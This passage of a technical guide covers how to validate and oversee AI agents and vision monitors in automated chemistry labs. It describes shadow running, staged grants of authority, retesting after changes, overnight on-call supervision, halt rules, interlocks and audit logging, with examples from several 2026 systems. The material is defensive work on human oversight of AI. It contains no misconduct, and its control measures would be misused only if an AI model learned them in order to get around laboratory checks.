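### Shadow running and staged authority

The next step is to run the monitor in shadow mode. It analyses live experiments and records what it would have done, but it can't stop anything, and people supervise the runs as before.

If staff check only the wells that the monitor flags, they can measure its precision but won't find the faults it misses. They also need to check a random sample of the wells it passed, preferably with a balance or a plate reader and without knowing the monitor's result. Shadow running is a slow way to measure recall because, at one bad well per plate, collecting 299 natural faults would take about 300 plates. It is therefore worth continuing to plant faults during this period, unannounced if possible.

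If the results meet the limits, the laboratory can widen the system's authority by stages:

| Stage | What the system may do | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record its decisions | False alarms within the limit over several days |
| Advice | Alert a person, who decides | Few misses in the sample of passed wells |
| Pause | Stop where waiting does no harm | Planted faults lead to a stop in time |
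| Correction | Retry reversible steps a fixed number of times | Failed retries end in the safe state |
| Night running | Work alone with a person on call | The on-call person answers and can act in time |

A system's authority to act unattended should apply only to the particular task it was tested on. Tests showing that it can safely retry a missed grasp of an empty vial do not show that it can safely do the same with a vial of acid.

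Some recent systems already have limits of this kind. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), chemists prepared the reaction plate, approved the limits of the campaign and switched on the agent, which then chose the order of the measurements and flagged failed transfers. The paper lists a tested trigger for human intervention as future work. A laboratory should have such a trigger before its first night run, and should test it at night as well as during the day.

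Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, connected an AI agent to a flow-chemistry robot called RoboChem-Flex. A technician at the machine must confirm the physical layout of the vials before any chemistry starts, and the software blocks a second campaign from running at the same time. The technician's check covers vials placed in the wrong positions, which the agent can't detect from its own files.

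### Changes that require retesting

A test result applies only to the configuration that the team tested. Möller and colleagues' other platform, RAISE, measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. During one campaign, the backlight shifted slightly relative to the droplet, so the software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. Two measurements failed, even though nobody had changed the code.

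Some changes need only a short retest:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Camera moved, refocused or replaced | Position markers and calibration, then planted faults |
| New lamp or moved backlight | Normal runs to reset the threshold, then planted faults with real liquids |
| New brand of labware | Dimensions, then planted faults with the new item |
| New reagent | Planted faults with that liquid or a safe lookalike |
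| New model version, threshold or prompt | The full stored test set, then shadow running |
| Hosted VLM updated by its provider | The same as for a new model version |

A hosted VLM is the hardest of these to control, because the provider can change it even when nothing in the laboratory changes. The laboratory should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and test the model on a standard set of stored images before each night run. At AEGIS's price of about $0.11 per check, testing images of 100 wells costs about $11. If the answers change beyond their usual variation, the laboratory should return the monitor to shadow mode. Stored images test only the model, so they can't reveal a moved camera or a fading lamp.

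The draft Annex 22 takes a similar approach to change. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, manufacturers would have to consider revalidation after any change to the model, its system or the physical objects it uses as input, which would include a new type of vial. The draft also barred generative AI and large language models from critical uses. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reconsidering this ban and called a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The annex was still a draft in November.

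### How people supervise laboratories at night

In most round-the-clock laboratories described so far, someone can be reached overnight. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes this arrangement at the A-Lab in Berkeley. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

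This arrangement handles faults that stop the machines. A misread crystal pattern or a short dispense stops nothing, so it wakes nobody.

Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, told Michigan Public (2026) that she used to rush the design of an experiment to leave time for pipetting. She now spends longer on the design so that the robots can do the work overnight. She and her colleague Jason Kelly stress that people still have to supply the questions and the constraints.

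The RoboChem-Flex campaign lasted five days and eight hours (128 hours), with some runs unattended overnight. The operator sent the agent 69 messages, about one every two hours. The robot was busy for only 34 hours and idle for much of the rest, mostly at night and during a stop of nearly two days to prepare hardware. The campaign was supervised with unattended stretches, as is probably true of much of the work described as autonomous.

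Möller and colleagues set their software to halt after five zero-yield or unreadable results in a row, since such a streak suggests a broken instrument. At about one measurement an hour, a fault could waste five hours before the software halts. The rule can also halt a working system if valid measurements often give zero. In an earlier campaign that people directed using the same robot, 27 of 50 experiments gave no yield. If those zeros fell at random, the rule would have stopped about two in three such campaigns even though nothing was wrong. Running a standard sample with a known yield every few hours would detect a broken instrument more directly.

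When a remote supervisor finds a fallen vial, someone usually has to come in and pick it up. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested remote repairs at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Operators used a 3D mouse and the view from a wrist camera to steer an arm through three staged repairs: finishing an interrupted transfer, replacing a missing vial holder and retrieving a dropped vial. Operators tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled the tilt of the gripper than when one knob controlled every movement, though the study had few participants.

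If the wrist camera is fogged or out of place, a person repairing the robot remotely works from the same bad picture as the software, so a second, fixed camera is worth its price. A remote operator also can't be sure that nobody has walked into the room, and should have no way to bypass the interlock on the door.

### Records for a later investigation

In the RAISE campaign, an incomplete record misdirected the optimiser. The program logged each of the two failed measurements as an angle of 180 degrees, a very poor result. Both mixtures were close to the best ones so far, and the false values pushed the optimiser away from them. An experimentalist traced the failures to the backlight. The agent had only the numbers, but when it reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. The revised program repeated failed measurements up to twice and, if they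 still failed, left the result blank.

*AI for Science in Space* (2026) distinguishes between a valid experiment with a disappointing result, an unreliable measurement and an equipment failure. Each needs a different entry in the record, because an optimiser that receives all three as low scores will wrongly treat unreliable measurements and equipment failures as evidence that the experimental conditions were poor.

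Raw data can show whether a result is real or comes from a failed measurement. The first experiment on RoboChem-Flex returned a yield of zero, which could have meant no product or a failed analysis. The system had saved the original spectrum as well as the yield, so the agent could check. It confirmed that all 32 scans had run and found no peak where the product should have appeared, so the zero was probably genuine.

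The equivalent record for a camera system is the full frame before and after every irreversible step, along with the exposure settings. AEGIS's 48-pixel crops are enough to compute a score but would not show a shifted lamp or a puddle beside the plate. Each image needs to be stored with the model's output, its confidence, the threshold, the model version and the exact prompt. Otherwise an investigator can't repeat the decision, especially after a provider has replaced the model.

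The machine's own data belong in the same record. Wu and colleagues' system stores video at 30 frames per second and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper 20 times a second, but it starts recording only when the operator presses a key. Investigating a fault also requires data from the minutes before it. At 5 megabits per second, one camera produces about 27 GB in a 12-hour night, which is little enough data for a laboratory to record continuously and delete the uneventful nights later.

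All the entries need a common clock and a run number. The clocks on AEGIS's robot and computer differed by about 25 seconds. With one transfer every 5 seconds, that difference, if uncorrected, would match each photograph to a well five transfers away. RAISE's messages carried no identifiers, so the system had to run its experiments one at a time to avoid assigning a result to the wrong mixture.

Records of a run can easily omit what people did, but a refilled bottle, an approved limit or a remote repair can explain a strange result as well as an image can. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* lists a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent decisions and human interventions as future work. Laboratories should keep such records at least until someone has independently confirmed the results, because a silent failure may not become apparent until weeks after the run.
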